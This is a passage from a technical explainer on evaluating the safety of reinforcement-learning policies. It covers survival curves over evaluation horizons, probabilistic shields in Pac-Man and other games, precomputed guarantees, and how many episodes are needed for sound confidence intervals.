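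Finally, the thesis gives one result per round, with no repeats of the training from different random starting points, and such repeats can vary a lot. In Cowling's robot experiment, four networks of the same type, trained on the same 200 recordings, moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, although their error scores differed by only about 1%. Such variation is unlikely to explain the rise from 9% to 58%, but it could explain part of the 12-point gap to the expert.

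## How the length of the horizon changes the result

The safety scores of the Pac-Man expert and the networks all come from 300-step games. A game that is safe for 300 steps is also safe for its first 100, so in a given batch of games, the share that stay safe can only stay level or fall as the horizon grows. A score of 58% therefore means little without its horizon, because it would be poor over 10 steps and very good over 10,000.

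A *survival curve* shows the share of episodes still safe after each step. It starts at 100% if the starting position is safe, and it never rises. The safe fraction is the height of this curve at the evaluation horizon.

### Converting a score into a rate per step

Scores from different horizons become easier to compare as a *violation rate per step*, which is the probability that a so far safe game has a violation at the next step. (Other fields call this the hazard rate.) If the rates at successive steps are p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the probability of staying safe for *H* steps is

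(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>H</sub>).

The simplest assumption is that the rate is the same number *p* at every step. The probability of staying safe is then (1 − p)<sup>H</sup>, and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − (safe fraction)<sup>1/H</sup>.

For the network that scored 58%, *p* is 1 − 0.58<sup>1/300</sup>, or about 0.0018, which is one loss in roughly 550 steps. The table applies the same conversion to all three policies. Only the 300-step column contains measurements, which come from Chakraborty. The last two columns are projections that hold only if the rate is constant.

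| Policy | Safe for 300 steps (measured) | Violation rate per step | Safe for 100 steps (projected) | Safe for 1,000 steps (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70% | 0.0012 | 89% | 30% |
| Network trained with sharp DAgger | 58% | 0.0018 | 83% | 16% |
| Network trained on random positions | 18% | 0.0057 | 56% | 0.3% |

The better network's violation rate is about 1.5 times the expert's, and the other network's is nearly 5 times as high as the expert's. Under the constant-rate assumption, these ratios are the same at every horizon, but the gaps between scores in percentage points change with its length. The gap between the expert and the better network would be 5 points at 100 steps and 12 points at 300. It would peak at 15 to 16 points at about 675 steps, then shrink as both scores approached zero.

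### Why the rate settles down in a long game

Chakraborty gives the three policies' safety only at 300 steps, so the results don't show whether their violation rates were constant. Violation rates should eventually become steady, at least in games where the same situations recur. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) explain the mathematical reason in *EigenSafe*, using the backward recursion for the safety probability. Each extra step of the horizon multiplies the list of safety probabilities, one for each safe state, by the same matrix of transition probabilities.

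A matrix has certain patterns of values that it only scales up or down without changing their shape. The scaling factors are its *eigenvalues*. When the same matrix multiplies a list again and again, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, called the *dominant* eigenvalue, outlasts all the others. After many steps *t*, the probability of having stayed safe from a starting state *s* is therefore approximately

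c × φ(s) × γ<sup>t</sup>.

Here γ is the dominant eigenvalue, which lies between 0 and 1, φ(s) measures how safe the starting state s is compared with other states, and *c* is a constant. The violation rate approaches 1 − γ per step regardless of the starting state.

In the three-state game from earlier, an open player stays open with probability 0.9 or becomes threatened with probability 0.1, and a threatened player escapes with probability 0.7 or stays threatened with probability 0.2. The eigenvalues are the solutions of

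(0.9 − γ)(0.2 − γ) − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0,

which are about 0.9887 and 0.1113. The larger one is the dominant eigenvalue, so in a long game the player loses at a rate of about 1.13% per step. This figure has a simple explanation. Among players who have survived for a long time, about 11.3% are under threat at any moment, and a threatened player has a 10% chance of being caught on the next move.

The first few steps are different because the starting position still matters:

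| Step | Violation rate, starting in the open | Violation rate, starting threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 2.22% |
| 3 | 1.11% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 1.12% | 1.14% |
| Long run | 1.13% | 1.13% |

The smaller eigenvalue, 0.1113, determines how fast the effect of the start wears off. The effect shrinks to about a ninth of its size at every step, but the survival curves never meet. After 300 steps, about 3.4% of players who started in the open are still safe, against 3.0% of those who started under threat, and the ratio stays the same from then on. Jang and colleagues show the same behaviour on a small grid where a robot sometimes slips off its intended path. On a logarithmic scale, the survival curves from three starting cells end up with the same slope but at different heights.

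Robotics researchers used this idea earlier to study machines that walk well but are certain to fall eventually. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) simulated a wheel made only of spokes as it rolled down an uneven slope. The wheel failed when it was too slow to tip over onto the next spoke. The eigenvalue γ was 0.999998446, so the average time to failure, 1/(1 − γ), was about 643,600 steps. The influence of the wheel's initial speed roughly halved with every step. A simulated two-legged walker was far more sensitive to how it started. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies the same calculation to learned walking policies.

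Jang and colleagues assume that the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. Pac-Man doesn't satisfy this assumption, because eaten pills never come back and a win ends the game safely. If a policy wins some of its games, the dominant eigenvalue is exactly 1 and the survival curve levels off above zero, so the 1,000-step projections above could be much too low. For example, if the 58% network had already won 40% of its games by step 300, its safe fraction could never drop below 40%, but the constant-rate projection for 1,000 steps is 16%. Chakraborty doesn't report how often these three policies won.

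### How constant the rate is in practice

Isaksen and Nealen (2015), in *Comparing Player Skill, Game Variants, and Learning Rates Using Survival Analysis*, measured the failure rate directly in a simple simulated game. Boxes pass below the player on a conveyor belt, and the player loses by mistiming a button tap for any box. The computer player aims for the middle of each box, but its timing varies at random. The chance of losing at the next box stayed the same throughout the game when the belt ran at a constant speed, but rose almost linearly with the number of boxes passed when the belt sped up after each one.

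Isaksen and Nealen also analysed more than 175 million plays of an online version of Flappy Bird, where people steer a bird through gaps between pipes. The game doesn't get harder as it goes on, yet the rate of losing fell steeply at higher scores. They attributed this to practice. To test this, they had 50,000 simulated players play the conveyor-belt game ten times each, with their timing improving after every game. When the scores were pooled, the rate of losing fell similarly.

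The player's skill and the difficulty stayed constant within each of those simulated games. The pooled rate fell because the less accurate players lost early, so the players who remained were mostly accurate. A falling pooled rate is therefore weak evidence that any single game gets safer as it goes on.

The same thing can happen when an evaluator pools different layouts, as in the Frozen Lake experiments. Suppose half the lakes carry a 1% risk per step and the other half 0.1%. Over 100 steps, 64% of all games stay safe. An evaluator who assumed a constant risk would project 26% for 300 steps, but the true figure is 39%. By then, 94% of the games that are still safe are on the lower-risk lakes, so the pooled risk has dropped from 0.55% to 0.16% per step. The Pac-Man games all took place in one maze, so they don't have this problem.

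A similar question has come up about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as fixing software. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need for the task. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord found that this fitted data from the evaluation organisation METR about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a more flexible curve showed the failure rate falling as a task went on for every agent.

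That conclusion has the pooling problem too, as Ord's original paper warned in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot rule out a constant or even rising rate within each task if some tasks are harder than others. Zhao also gave two language models the same kind of task at two lengths. The models did worse on the first steps, which both versions shared, when the task had twice as many steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause.

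The Pac-Man network's input doesn't include the step limit, so the first 100 steps of a 300-step game are as dangerous as a 100-step game. An evaluator can therefore use one batch of 300-step games to measure the fraction that stay safe at any shorter horizon. But a language model may behave differently from the start of a longer task.

Recording when each failure happens directly tests the constant-rate assumption. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) recorded this for language models that could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. The models took the small reward at the start in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%. If they had taken it in 6.2% of the remaining runs at every step, the total would have been 72%. Pooling results from eight models and many different prompts probably explains part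 of the difference.

### When a longer game reverses the ranking

If two policies both have constant violation rates, the one with the lower rate has a higher fraction of safe episodes at every horizon. If the rates change during the game, the survival curves can cross, so the ranking can depend on the horizon.

Suppose policy A loses 10% of its games in the first 20 steps and none after that, while policy B loses at a constant rate of 0.05% per step.

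| Horizon | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90% | 95% |
| 300 steps | 90% | 86% |
| 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% |

B scores higher up to step 210, and A scores higher from step 211. Someone who tested both policies for 100 steps would choose B, which is the wrong choice for a 300-step game. Converting the scores into constant failure rates would make the error worse, because A's projected score would fall from 90% at 100 steps to 73% at 300 and 35% at 1,000, when it actually stays at 90%.

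Jang and colleagues propose the dominant eigenvalue as an overall measure of a policy's safety, with values closer to 1 being safer. A's eigenvalue is 1 and B's is 0.9995, so by this measure A is the safer policy. That is correct for very long games, but for a 100-step task the eigenvalue favours the policy that loses twice as often. It leaves out everything that happens before the rate settles. The other half of their measure, φ(s), would reveal A's weakness, because it would be much lower at A's starting position than at the positions after the opening.

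### Choosing a horizon

If the task has a natural length, that is the obvious horizon. If it doesn't, an evaluator can look for a length beyond which the result hardly changes. Chakraborty checked this for wins in Frozen Lake. A model checker calculated that the best policy, given unlimited time, would reach the target in 93% of games on average. In simulated games limited to 1,000 steps, the policy also reached it in 93%. A robot at the target can no longer fall into a hole, so the safe fraction would stay at about 93% or higher however long the games ran. Chakraborty gives no similar check for Pac-Man's 300-step horizon.

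A badly chosen horizon can hide real differences. The spoked wheel would fail about once in 2,100 runs of 300 steps, so nearly every short test would give it a perfect score. A very long horizon can be just as uninformative, because almost every game becomes unsafe. In a projection to 3,000 steps, the Pac-Man expert would stay safe in about 3% of games and the better network in about 0.4%. Researchers should also fix the horizon before they see results, so that they can't pick the length that favours their own method.

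Horizons can vary a lot even within one paper. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in six environments, with episodes of 40 to 1,000 steps. They set a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The last column below shows the constant per-step risk that would reach this limit by the end of one episode.

| Environment | Steps per episode | Allowed probability of a violation | Equivalent violations per 100,000 steps |
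|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 40 | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 100 | 5% | 51 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 250 | 5% | 21 |
| Bridge crossing, both versions | 600 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Pac-Man | 1,000 | 1% | 1.0 |

The two colour-bomb environments have the same 5% allowance, but the first allows a rate 2.5 times as high over its shorter episodes. The allowed rates in the first colour-bomb environment and Pac-Man differ about fiftyfold. The allowance has no time limit, so a policy that satisfies it is safe enough at any length. Episode length matters when someone tests a policy without that guarantee, because a short episode may end before the policy has used up its allowance.

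In media streaming, the horizon changes what counts as a violation. The player keeps a data buffer filled and may use a "fast" action in at most half of the episode's 40 steps. No policy can break this rule before step 21, so stopping the test after 20 steps would give every policy a score of 100%. Doubling the episode to 80 steps would raise the limit from 20 fast actions to 40.

Publishing the whole survival curve is the best protection against a misleading horizon. This requires no extra games, only a record of the step at which each violation happened. A game that Pac-Man has won should count as safe for the rest of the curve. Standard survival software can instead treat it as having dropped out of the study, and the curve would then estimate how safe Pac-Man would be if winning didn't end the danger. The far end of the curve is also less reliable when few games are left. Isaksen and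 Nealen left out the rates for scores that fewer than 1% of games reached, or fewer than 0.1% where they had more data.

Summarising the curve in one number brings back some of the problem. Bogdanov and colleagues report the area under the curve up to the horizon, which is the average number of steps before a failure or the end of the run. Over 300 steps, this average would be about 271 for policy A and 279 for policy B. B would score higher even though A finishes more of its 300-step games safely, because B's failures tend to come later.

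## Safety over the next few moves and safety over a whole game

The Pac-Man expert chooses each move by looking 8 steps ahead, although the evaluation horizon is 300 steps. It repeats this calculation after every move, so it never calculates the chance of surviving the whole game. Many shields work the same way, and a shield that makes the next few moves very safe can still allow many games to become unsafe.

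### How a shield filters moves

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out a typical rule. With a look-ahead horizon of *h* steps, the shield does the following at every move:

1. It scores each action by the chance of staying safe for *h* steps after taking it, assuming the safest possible play afterwards. The backward recursion from the second section supplies these chances.
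2. It keeps every action that scores at least 1 − θ, where θ is the risk allowed.
3. If no action scores that high, it keeps those within a small margin κ of the best score.
4. The policy picks one of the remaining actions.

In most of their experiments, θ was 5% and κ was 1 percentage point.

The threatened player in the three-state game can run or wait in a corner. Over one step, running is 90% safe and waiting is 92% safe, so a shield with θ = 10% allows both actions. Over two steps, running is 88.4% safe and waiting is 84.6% safe. Neither reaches 90%, so the shield falls back on the margin and allows only running.

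Other shields compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed threshold. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no higher than the lowest risk available. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

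Chakraborty and colleagues compare chances of survival instead of risks. Their exact advice keeps only the best moves. When they use a neural network's less accurate scores, they keep any move that scores at least 90% of the best score. If the safest move carries a 1% risk, this 90% rule allows risks of up to 10.9%, while Jansen's rule with δ = 0.5 allows risks of up to 2%.

### Why short-term safety does not add up to a safe game

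Suppose a policy has a 99% chance of surviving each 10-step stretch, whatever happened before. A 300-step game contains thirty such stretches, so the chance of surviving all of them is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 74%. To stay safe in 95% of games, the policy would need about a 99.8% chance of surviving each stretch. If we assume a constant violation rate, the Pac-Man expert's 70% implies an average chance of about 99% of surviving 8 steps.

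This arithmetic assumes that each stretch starts from an equally good position. A short look-ahead doesn't ensure that, because the safest move for the next few steps can lead to a worse position. In the three-state game, a player that maximises its chance of surviving one step always waits in the corner when threatened, so it never gets back into the open. Starting in the open, it has a 24% chance of surviving 30 steps. A player that looks two steps ahead always runs, and has a 72% chance.

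A longer look-ahead fixes that mistake, but a shield can also allow the same risk more than once. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the player makes two choices, each between a safe action and one with a 10% risk, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking one risky action brings the total risk to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%.

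If the limit is 20%, a shield that checks each action against this limit allows the first risky action, because the total risk is 19% if the player is careful afterwards. At the second choice, the risk from that point on is again 19%, so the shield allows the risky action there too. The player then exceeds the limit, even though both checks covered the rest of the game, because the shield keeps no record of the risk already taken.

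Keeping a record doesn't solve the problem completely. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit between 0% and 100% in every game and leave unchanged every policy that already stays within it. In their proof, the player enters either a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always loses. A shield acting in the left room can't tell what the policy would have done in the right one, so it must either interfere with an acceptable policy or let an unacceptable one through.

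Brorholt and colleagues measured how much the look-ahead horizon matters by training policies under shields with different horizons, then using a model checker to calculate how often those policies would have an unsafe episode. In their "gravity" environment, the player earns rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. In "crossroads", the player chooses at the start between a safe road and a riskier one with higher rewards, and each road takes 100 steps.

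| Look-ahead horizon | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Average reward, gravity | Unsafe episodes, crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 47.1% | 24.6 | 40.1% |
| 25 steps | 21.5% | 22.2 | 40.1% |
| 50 steps | 13.2% | 19.4 | 40.1% |
| 100 steps | 4.0% | 8.3 | 0% |
| 200 steps | 1.5% | 1.2 | 0% |

Looking further ahead made the gravity policies much safer, but they lost nearly all their reward. At the crossroads, where the shield has to block the risky road at the start, even a 75-step look-ahead made no difference. Only a 100-step look-ahead showed enough of the danger.

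Results in three other environments changed little. One of them is an aircraft simulation whose episodes last only 20 steps, so a 25-step look-ahead covers the whole flight. About 8.3% of its episodes were unsafe, although θ was 5%. The shield rarely found an action that met the threshold and mostly used the fallback in step 3. A shield's threshold therefore can't replace a measured or calculated safety figure.

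### Shielded Pac-Man with one to four ghosts

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on a Pac-Man player that was still learning. They recorded how each ghost moved in small mazes, depending on Pac-Man's approximate position. They used these records to build a probability model of the ghosts, which they reused in larger mazes. The shield ignored the food, which reduced the number of states in one maze from about 10<sup>50</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>.

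That was still too many, so they limited the look-ahead to 10 steps and considered only the positions that Pac-Man and the ghosts could reach in that time. They had two other reasons for a short horizon. With unlimited time, the ghosts are often certain to catch Pac-Man whatever it does, so a shield with no time limit couldn't separate good moves from bad ones. Errors in the ghost model also accumulate with every step.

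The player learned by trial and error from only three facts: the distance to the nearest pill, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The results are averages over 300 training games in each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
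| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Each of these games ended when Pac-Man had eaten everything or a ghost had caught it, so the win rate is also the share of games without a violation. The shield raised that share from 4% to 84% with one ghost, but four ghosts caught Pac-Man in practically every game, with or without the shield.

The score in the four-ghost maze nevertheless rose by almost 470 points. The scoring is the same as in the 9 × 21 maze, so an average score of 340 means that Pac-Man ate at least about 90 pills per game before it was caught. The shield seems to have delayed the violation without preventing it. The safe fraction does not measure this delay, and an evaluator who looked only at the score could easily have thought the player had become safe.

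Jansen and colleagues explain that when there are three or four ghosts, a ten-step shield can't protect Pac-Man from encirclement long enough to finish the game. Encirclement develops slowly, and ghosts may start to cut off the exits while they are more than ten steps away. By the time the shield detects the danger, every remaining move may be bad.

A time-saving shortcut may have made this worse. Jansen and colleagues calculated the danger from each ghost separately and then combined the results. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, it can escape either ghost by running towards the other. The separate calculations could therefore each show a safe way out even when no route avoids both ghosts. The paper doesn't test how often this happened.

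The table isn't enough to tell how much of the decline is due to the ghosts, because the mazes also get larger, with more food to collect and longer games. The figures also come from training, when the player still made some random moves. The tree search of Chakraborty and colleagues stayed safe in 90% of games against four ghosts with an even shorter safety look-ahead of 8 steps. This doesn't contradict Jansen's result, because the maze was smaller than the 27 × 25 one, the ghosts wandered at random, and the player was much stronger. It shows that a short look-ahead can be enough in an easier game.

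### How good is the 70% expert?

The expert's 70% is the natural standard for the networks that imitate it, but a player that maximises survival over 8 steps doesn't necessarily maximise survival over 300.

The expert picks at random among moves that tie for the best 8-step score. If no ghost can reach Pac-Man within 8 steps, every move scores 100%, so it wanders. It doesn't prefer a junction with several exits to a long corridor, and it doesn't try to finish the food, which would end the danger. A player that looked further ahead could use these quiet periods to get into a better position.

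The tree search chooses among the same tied moves and stayed safe in 90% of games, so a policy can almost certainly beat the expert by about 20 percentage points in this maze. Part of that gap probably comes from shorter games, since the tree search also tries to eat the food. With the network's advice in place of the exact advice, the tree search stayed safe in only 71% of games.

Without the food, the maze has about 10<sup>7</sup> states, which a model checker should be able to handle. Backward recursion, with 300 passes through those states, would give the exact best possible chance of avoiding the ghosts for 300 steps. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report this figure.

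The published state counts leave some doubt about how easy this would be. The 25 pills can multiply the number of states by at most 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million. If the full game has 10<sup>16</sup> states, at least 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> remain when the pills are ignored, which is slightly over the practical limit of 10<sup>8</sup>. But the four ghosts behave identically, so the calculation can ignore which is which, dividing the number by up to 24, to about 10<sup>7</sup>.

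The result would be a lower bound on the best possible safety rate in the real game. The safest policy that ignores food can make the same moves when there is food, and eating the last pill by accident would only end the game safely. If this bound were 95%, the expert's 70% would look poor. If it were 72%, the expert would be close to the best at pure dodging, and most of the tree search's advantage would come from winning early. Until someone does the calculation, the 12-point gap between the network and the expert measures how well the network imitates the expert, not how far it is from the safest possible play.

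### Guarantees calculated in advance

A measured safe fraction describes only games already played. Several methods instead calculate an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and they differ mainly in how much information about the game they require.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) analyses a neural network that has already been trained. Its method, MOSAIC, is for systems with continuous states, such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. It requires an exact model of how the system moves and how often the controls fail. In the paper's tests, each action had a 20% chance of happening twice.

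MOSAIC divides the possible starting states into boxes, each covering a range of positions and speeds. For each box, it calculates upper and lower limits on the network's outputs. If these limits show that the network takes the same action everywhere in the box, MOSAIC calculates a new box that contains every state the action could lead to. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again. It counts a whole box as a failure if any state in it is a failure. The final figure is therefore an upper limit on the probability of failure from any starting state in the original box, and the true probability may be much lower.

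This guarantee covers infinitely many starting states, which no number of test games can do. But the longest horizon Bacci and Parker reached was 7 steps, and the analysis took about 50 minutes for one test system and 30 for the other. Bacci and Parker had trained the networks on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A 7-step guarantee covers only a small part of an episode that long, just as 8 safe steps cover only a small part of a Pac-Man game.

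*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from the same researchers, extends the method to networks that choose their actions partly at random. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) removes the time limit by running the network on each state of a model to get its action and passing the result to a model checker. The Pac-Man network would still be hard to check because the model would have to include the food.

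The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues provides a guarantee for whole episodes. It gives the player a risk budget, such as a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Before each move, the player assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, can't exceed the current budget, and no state's budget can be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state.

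Suppose the budget is 1%, and an action leads to a dangerous state with probability 0.1 and to a quiet one with probability 0.9. If the lowest achievable risks from those states are 5% and 0.2%, the action needs a budget of at least 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.68%, so the shield allows it. The player can assign the remaining 0.32% to either state or leave it unused.

The player carries its remaining risk budget from move to move, so it can't use the same risk twice. This also deals with the two rooms in Heck's proof, because the player has to divide the 50% between them before chance decides which one it enters. It can take the fatal action in one room only if it leaves none of the budget for the other.

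Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained under this shield respects the limit, both during and after training. The method requires knowing every transition probability that affects safety, and the limit must be achievable. Their Pac-Man test had one ghost and just over 100,000 states, excluding the coins. With several ghosts and no way to end the game, the lowest achievable risk over unlimited time may be 100%, in which case no useful limit would exist. Adding a countdown to the state would restrict the guarantee to 300 steps but could make the model up to 300 times larger.

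Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, in *SPoRt* (2025), need no model. They start with a base policy already known to be fairly safe and play about 10,000 episodes with it. From the number of violations they calculate an upper limit on its violation probability, which in their experiment was 0.9%. They then adjust the policy to do its task faster, but never let it choose an action with more than α times the probability the base policy gives it. Over *T* steps, this yields

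new policy's violation probability ≤ base policy's limit × α<sup>T</sup>.

The limit can be calculated before the new policy plays any episodes, but it grows quickly as α increases. In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps while avoiding a hazard. At α = 1.12, the limit was about 10%, and successful episodes were 2.1% shorter than before. By about α = 1.25, the limit reached 100%, so it ruled nothing out. Limits calculated from 1,000 test episodes with the new policy stayed near 2.5% over the same range.

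In a 300-step game, keeping the limit at 10% would require an α of at most 1.008, so no action's probability could grow by more than 0.8%. The Pac-Man network couldn't serve as a base policy because it always plays its highest-scoring move. Every other move has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by α.

Learning the model from experience is a compromise between having a complete model and having none. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities aren't. As the player explores, the method estimates a range for each probability and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a cautious shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

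A cautious shield can keep blocking a safe action, because the player then can't collect the data that might show the action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the player ignore the shield on the 5% of moves when it explores at random. Their method doesn't guarantee a safety limit for whole episodes, and caution didn't always help. In the aircraft simulation, the cautious shields sometimes kept the player on the first tolerable route it had found when a safer one may have existed.

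Two related methods attach a confidence level to the learned model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed set of recorded data to build ranges that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, then assumes the worst case within them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly learns a set of models from sampled transitions and restricts the player to policies that are safe for every model in the set. Its guarantee fails only if the true game lies outside that set, which has a small, stated probability.

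### What playing the games adds

Measurement works for games too large to analyse. It also estimates the actual probability of a violation, whereas a guarantee gives only an upper limit. A policy with a guaranteed limit of 1% might violate the rule in 0.9% of games or in none, and its owner may want to know which.

The fraction of safe episodes can also show that a guarantee rests on a wrong model. The proof behind a 1% limit applies to the ghosts in the model, and the ghosts in the game may behave differently. If a policy with that limit had violations in 30 of 1,000 games, the model would almost certainly be wrong, because a true probability of 1% or less would produce that many less than once in a million tests. Violations in 3 of 100 games, the same proportion, would be weak evidence, because a policy at exactly the 1% limit would have at least that many about 8% of the time.

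## How many games a reliable estimate needs

Every episode is either safe or unsafe, so a batch of games works like repeated tosses of a biased coin. Let *p* be the policy's true probability of staying safe up to the evaluation horizon. If *k* out of *n* games stay safe, the estimate of *p* is the safe fraction, k/n. It is right on average, but any one batch can come out too high or too low. The typical size of the miss is the *standard error*:

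√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a policy that stays safe in 58% of games, the standard error of the estimate is 4.9 percentage points with 100 games and 1.6 points with 1,000. About two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

### Fixing the number of games in advance

The standard error depends on *p*, which nobody knows before the test. Hoeffding's bound avoids this problem. Let ε be the largest error the evaluator will accept, and δ the accepted chance of a larger one. Whatever *p* is, the number of games is sufficient if

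n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| Largest error | Games for 95% confidence | Games for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Extra confidence is cheap and extra precision is expensive. With 100 games, the bound guarantees only an error below 13.6 points at 95% confidence.

Chakraborty and colleagues state the bound for total reward, where the number of games needed also grows with the square of the range of possible rewards. Pac-Man scores can range from −800 to about 725, so the 738 games needed to estimate the safe fraction to within 5 percentage points give the average score only to within about 76 points.

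They add that fewer games are usually enough in practice. On one Frozen Lake layout, the best policy's exact chance of reaching the target was 82.7%, and they judged the estimates from under 100 games to be good. At that probability, the standard error with 100 games is still 3.8 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a good policy from a bad one but too large to rank two similar ones.

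The bound also assumes that the games are independent and share the same policy and starting conditions. Games played during training break this assumption because the policy changes from one game to the next. Repeated games on the same layout also break it if the aim is to measure how a policy does across layouts in general. The Frozen Lake test had 100 games on each of 1,000 layouts. If the policy always succeeded on some layouts and always failed on the rest, 99 of the 100 games on each layout would add no information. A score of 93% would then have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, ten times that of 100,000 independent games.

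### Intervals that keep their promise

After the games, an evaluator can report a *confidence interval*, a range calculated from the results. The textbook version, the *normal interval*, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured safe fraction, which also replaces *p* in the formula for the standard error. For 58 safe games out of 100, the interval is 48.3% to 67.7%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead. Its lower end is the value of *p* at which a result at least as good as the one observed would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the value at which a result at least as bad would have the same chance. For 58 out of 100, the interval is 47.7% to 67.8%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

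The normal 95% confidence interval is unreliable when the true fraction is near 100%, where a safe policy should be. Suppose a policy stays safe in 99% of games and the evaluator plays 100. There is a 37% chance that all 100 are safe. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which misses the true value. Across all possible results, the interval contains the true value only about 63% of the time.

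Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a precisely stated property from simulated runs, with a stated error bound. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a method *sound* if its intervals contain the true value at a rate no lower than the stated confidence level, whatever that value is. The normal interval is unsound because it reaches that level only on average over all possible values. The Clopper-Pearson interval and intervals calculated from Hoeffding's bound are sound. Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checking tools use unsound methods.

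Clopper-Pearson is recommended over Hoeffding because it needs fewer games. Its interval is widest when half the games are safe, so an evaluator can plan for that case. At 95% confidence, about 400 games then give an error of at most 5 percentage points, and about 9,700 give at most 1 point. Both numbers are a little over half of what Hoeffding requires.

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python tool that implements these methods for any environment with the Gymnasium interface. The user writes a short function that marks each episode as 1 or 0, for example by whether it ended in a collision. The tool plays the episodes and returns an interval. Unlike earlier tools of this kind, it needs only a playable copy of the game, not a formal model.

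The user can set a number of episodes or a target precision. The tool chooses the statistical method, but it uses a sound one only if the user requests it. In the developers' tests at default settings, Clopper-Pearson needed about twice as many episodes as the normal interval. The extra episodes add little time for a network that plays in milliseconds.

### When every game is safe

One of PyDSMC's published tests shows the problem with the normal interval. A network had to cross a small grid, called Minigrid, while avoiding three randomly moving obstacles. After 1,000 episodes, the estimated collision probability reached the target precision at 0.0, with an interval of [0.0, 0.0], which taken literally means that collisions are impossible.

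If the probability of a violation is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* games is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a sound upper limit on *q*, is the value that makes this chance 2.5%. For 1,000 games without a collision, the limit is 1 − 0.025<sup>1/1000</sup>, or about 0.37%, so up to one episode in 270 could still end in a collision.

An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side and solve (1 − q)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is about 3/n. So after *n* games without a violation, the violation probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the *rule of three*.

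| Games, all safe | Rule of three | Exact one-sided limit | Upper end of the exact two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.037% |

The first row applies to the 15-episode batches mentioned in the first section. Even a perfect score on one such batch can't show that a policy meets a 95% safety target.

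The Minigrid evidence was probably stronger than 1,000 episodes would provide. PyDSMC measured several properties in the same run, and one of them needed 249,000 episodes. If none of those ended in a collision, the upper limit falls to about 0.0015%. The two limits differ by a factor of about 250, but the printed interval is the same. Reporting the counts, such as "0 collisions in 249,000 episodes", would have distinguished the two cases.

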